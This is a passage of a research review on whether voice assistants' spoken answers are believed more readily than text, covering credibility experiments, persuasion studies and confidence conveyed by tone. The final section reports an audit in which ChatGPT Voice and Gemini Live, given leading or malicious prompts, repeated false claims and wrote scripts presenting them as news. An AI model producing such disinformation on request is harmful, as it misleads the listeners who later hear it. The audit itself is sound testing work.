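In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered readers' ratings about as much as citing a poor source did, but it made no difference to listeners. In the second experiment, it made no difference to readers either, and Gaiser and Utz report that they could not replicate the interaction (*p* = 0.17). That is not entirely consistent with their table of estimates for the second experiment, which shows a significant interaction for answers without a source (*p* = 0.006). It is therefore uncertain whether leaving out the source affects listeners less than readers.

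Listeners gave similar ratings both times, finding an answer with no source as credible as one from a reputable source. This matters for real assistants because an audit of Alexa, cited by Gaiser and Utz, found that most of its answers to news questions had no identifiable source. An assistant that took its answer from a lifestyle magazine would seem less credible if it named the magazine than if it gave no source.

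In March 2026, Gaiser defended a doctoral dissertation on the credibility of smart speakers. IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from the Tübingen research institute where she wrote it, reports that users like the convenience of these devices and rarely question their answers. It also repeats the finding that people rate spoken information as more credible even when it has no source. Gaiser suggests interactive functions that let users verify an answer, but warns that these will work only if people use them instead of accepting the first answer they hear. The chatbot experiments support that warning, since most participants never followed a link. The summary gives no figures for how well such functions work in speech.

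### Whether the voice was responsible

In Gaiser and Utz's study, readers judged a search engine and listeners judged a smart speaker, so the groups differed in more than whether the answer was written or spoken. People may expect a search engine to list competing results of mixed quality, and a single search result could therefore seem less authoritative than a direct reply. A fairer comparison would have the same assistant answer one group in text and the other in speech.

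Some evidence suggests that format affects how believable an answer seems. People rated identical text as more credible when it appeared as a simulated reply from ChatGPT or Alexa than when it appeared as a Wikipedia article, even though they rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy of the three in general. The ChatGPT reply was written, so a voice can't be the whole explanation. A conversational reply may seem credible because it answers the question directly, or because text that streams onto the screen is harder to check for errors than a static page.

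Another objection is that Gaiser and Utz used Alexa but did not report the voice's gender, apparent age or accent, all of which can affect listeners' impressions. Some participants may also have recognised Alexa and let their opinion of Amazon's product influence their judgements.

A later experiment tested accents by playing eight synthetic voices, four American and four British, to 199 American students. Each student heard eight statements, half of them inaccurate, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 100. The students rated accurate statements 12 points higher than inaccurate ones when the voice was American, but only 8 points higher when it was British (*p* < 0.05). Students who rarely or never used voice assistants also rated statements in British voices 3.7 points higher than those in American voices, while regular users rated the two accents about the same.

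These results support the objection, because they suggest that a feature of the voice can change how well people separate true statements from false ones. They are weak evidence about British accents in particular. The smaller gap appeared only when students rated accuracy, not when they rated how believable or authentic the information was. The researchers analysed eight ratings and tested several effects on each, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The experiment also had no written condition, so it can't show whether any voice was more believable than text. Like the German experiments, it measured belief, not acceptance or rejection.

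The role people give to an assistant may also affect whether they believe it. In *Believe It or Not?*, Sarigul, Schneider and Utz (2025) study how credible voice assistants are in different social roles and types of relationship with the user.

### Speech added to a written answer

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone saw the answers as text, and half also heard a synthetic voice read them. Because the listeners could reread the words, any extra belief in what they heard is less likely to come from difficulty in checking it. The system called itself "I" for some people and "the system" for others.

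People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate on a four-point scale. A typical participant's estimated chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" rose from about 33% to 38%. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The choice between "I" and "the system" had no consistent effect on any of these ratings.

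The effect on accuracy ratings is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The estimate is about 0.1, and the paper gives its standard error as 0.004. But each person belonged to only one group, and people differed greatly in how generously they rated answers, with a variance of 2.44. The standard error should therefore be at least

√(2.44 / 2165) ≈ 0.034,

which is about eight times as large and close to the standard errors in the paper's models of the other two ratings. With this correction, the effect is still about three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. It would arise by chance in roughly one experiment in 200.

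The experiment measured how much people believed the answers, but did not vary whether the answers were correct. If most of the answers were correct, the voice made people's ratings more accurate. The voice would be harmful if it increased belief in false answers just as much, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

People also rated the system as more human-like when it spoke, and those who found it more human-like tended to trust it more. This is only weak evidence that human-likeness makes a voice credible, because the human-likeness questionnaire included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent", which overlaps with trust. The voice also didn't detectably raise overall trust, as it should have if human-likeness were the main cause of trust.

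### Hearing about risks and benefits

Human voices can have a similar effect. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a mat that charges devices wirelessly. Each description covered both advantages and disadvantages, and participants either read it or heard a recording of a person reading it neutrally. They then rated the technology's risks and benefits from 1 to 9.

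In the first experiment, with 202 people, listeners rated benefits 2.4 points higher than risks, and readers rated them 1.6 points higher (*p* = 0.03). In a second experiment, with 389 people, the gaps were 2.0 points for listeners and 1.5 for readers. Listeners also reported warmer feelings towards the technologies, which partly accounted for the difference. In a third, preregistered experiment, the effect appeared for new technologies but not for familiar ones such as nuclear energy and pesticides.

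Geipel and colleagues suggest that people have no settled opinion of something new, so their feelings at the moment influence them more. By the same reasoning, a voice should affect belief most when a listener knows little about the question, which is usually why people ask a voice assistant. But the experiments measured opinions about risks and benefits, which had no right answer. Listeners also became more favourable even though they heard the advantages and disadvantages in the same voice. If a voice simply made every statement more believable, it should have strengthened both sides.

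### Whether speech is more persuasive

Research on advertising gives less reason to think that voice is more persuasive than text. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports an experiment in which 450 people used a virtual assistant that promoted a brand. One version used text, and two used voice, one of them with a written record of the conversation. People found the text version more human-like, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Those who found the assistant more human-like also liked the brand more and were more inclined to buy it.

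The voice took more mental effort to follow, and this extra effort was associated with greater awareness that the assistant was trying to sell something. Gaiser and Utz suspect instead that effort leaves listeners with less attention for criticism. Both could be true if a demanding message makes people warier of the speaker's motives but more likely to miss errors in the details, though neither set of experiments tested this.

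These are indirect effects, in which the voice changes a perception and the perception then goes with an outcome. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the voice's effects on human-likeness and mental effort, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the links from those perceptions to the outcome, then

total effect = direct effect + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

An indirect effect can therefore exist without any overall difference between voice and text. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), a doctoral thesis that also compares text and voice assistants, reports no overall difference in people's attitude to the brand, willingness to consider buying it, or awareness of the sales intent. People did remember more of the brand's content from text. The evidence for the links *b*₁ and *b*₂ is also weaker than the evidence for the comparison between voice and text, because researchers can assign people to a voice at random but can't assign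 them to find it human-like.

Two smaller experiments gave conflicting results. In *How social cues in virtual assistants influence concerns and persuasion*, 180 people received a recommendation from a smart speaker, a voice on a phone or text on a phone's screen. They found the text most persuasive, and the smart speaker raised the most concern about security. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2024), 212 people received advice about a camera, and a voice was more persuasive than text when its stress and intonation fitted what the user already knew. People also found this voice more human-like and more personal.

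Differences in voice quality could explain why some of these results conflict. A flat or awkward voice may remind people that they are dealing with a machine, whereas text leaves them free to imagine a person. More natural speech could reverse this, so findings with older voices may not hold for current assistants. All of these experiments measured persuasion. Someone who buys a recommended camera hasn't necessarily accepted a false statement, and whether someone likes a brand is a poor guide to whether they would reject a wrong answer to a factual question.

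### What people did when they could reject answers

In the 2021 experiment by González and colleagues, people had to reject wrong answers, and those who read the evidence sentence judged the same assistant as those who heard it. Listeners accepted slightly more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than readers did, as we would expect if a voice makes answers more believable. They accepted 60% of answers overall, compared with 57% for readers, and their response bias (*c*) was about −0.31, compared with −0.21.

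That difference is small enough to be chance, so the evidence from decisions is compatible with a small increase in belief but does not establish one. Robbemond and colleagues' listeners also gave slightly higher credibility ratings than their readers did. Listeners' *d′* was no lower than readers', which doesn't reproduce the German finding that listeners are worse at separating true from false, at least when the evidence is one sentence long.

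Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the 2021 experiment, people knew that the assistant made mistakes, lost money when they accepted one, and heard a percentage that often gave them reason to be careful. The German participants had no such warning or incentive. A voice may have more influence on people who have no reason to doubt it, and their situation is closer to how people use an assistant at home.

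### Whether a voice can convey doubt

When people are unsure, they often hesitate, slow down or let their pitch rise at the end of a sentence. A voice assistant usually delivers a guess in the same fluent tone as a well-supported fact. About half of the participants who heard bare answers in the 2021 experiment wanted the assistant's voice to change with its certainty. That may be only about a dozen people, because so few comments were usable. Still, the request is sensible, since the recordings gave no indication of how sure the system was.

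A doubtful tone, like a written "I'm not sure", would help only if the assistant used it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are right, and it sounds doubtful for 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Its doubtful answers would then be right 22% of the time, and its confident answers 73% of the time. A listener who accepted only the confident answers would decide correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepted every answer.

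Any faults in the confidence score would carry over to the tone. With the scores from the 2021 experiment, the assistant would have helped by sounding doubtful when it wrongly named Saint Anthony of Padua (37%). But it would also have sounded doubtful when it correctly said that *Marco Polo* ran for two seasons (41%), and fairly confident when it gave the wrong number of teams in the National League (60%).

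A spoken percentage, which clearly beat the bare answer in 2021 and added only 1.5 seconds to it, already conveys the same information more precisely. The precision matters because people need different levels of certainty for different decisions. If accepting a right answer gains *g* and accepting a wrong one loses *l*, accepting is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds

*l* / (*g* + *l*).

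When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, as in 2021, a listener should accept any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, and a voice with two tones could show which answers those are. Someone asking about a dose of medicine might lose 19 times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one, so they would need an answer to be at least 95% likely to be right. A voice that sounds confident above 50% would mislead them, but a spoken percentage would work in both cases.

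Conveying a system's confidence through tone takes little or no extra time, and listeners may respond to it without having to interpret a number. But they could mistake a pause for a slow connection or a rising pitch for a question. They would also have to learn that the tone reflects the system's confidence and isn't just the way it usually speaks.

Engineers have worked on making synthetic speech sound unsure. *Believing Anthropomorphism* cites *Synthesising Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson on vocal effort and hesitation. But a voice that sounds unsure may not help people reject wrong answers. An experiment to test whether it does would have to compare a tone that matches the system's confidence with a neutral voice, a spoken percentage, and a tone that varies at random. The random tone is necessary because hesitation might make people more cautious in general,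 so that they accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

In the camera experiment, a voice with well-chosen stress and intonation persuaded people more than text did. The same control over speech that would let an assistant express doubt could also make its confident mistakes more convincing.

### How often voice assistants repeat false claims

The harm from a believable voice depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They gave the assistants 20 false claims, five each about health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation.

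Each assistant got three prompts about every claim. The neutral prompt was a question about whether the claim was true. The leading prompt was a request for details, worded as if the claim were true. The malicious prompt was a request for a script that presented the claim as fact, such as a radio report. The table shows how often each assistant repeated the claims.

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
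|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malicious | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 60 |

(The opening sentence of the audit swaps the malicious-prompt figures for ChatGPT and Gemini. The figures here follow the audit's later text and its chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, and they add up to the published totals.)

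The totals of 22% and 23% exaggerate the risk to someone asking an honest question, because most of the failures came from malicious prompts. A person who requests a fake news report knows it is fake, so the danger is to others who hear the recording. For neutral questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each failed once in 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Leading questions are a more realistic worry, since someone who has heard a rumour may ask why the event happened instead of whether it did.

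Alexa+ never repeated a false claim. Amazon credits its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press and Reuters. The audit's headline also presents access to accurate news as a way to prevent false claims, but Blachez and colleagues acknowledge that the companies don't disclose enough to explain the differences. An assistant could also get a perfect score by refusing to answer, because the audit counted only repeated falsehoods as failures. Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which is more useful to a listener than a refusal.

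The audit doesn't show whether assistants make more errors in speech than in text, because it didn't test the same claims on text versions of them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a failure rate of more than 28% among 11 chatbots in January 2026, but it used a different set of ten claims. Such figures can also go out of date quickly. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published that August, chatbots did better than the journalists had expected on 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, though some of the AI summaries above search results were more concerning.

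These audits did not test whether listeners believed the answers. False claims that are already circulating are also an unusual test, because companies can prepare for them and news organisations have often debunked them. An error such as a wrong number of baseball teams gets no such attention, so a listener would have to notice it without help.
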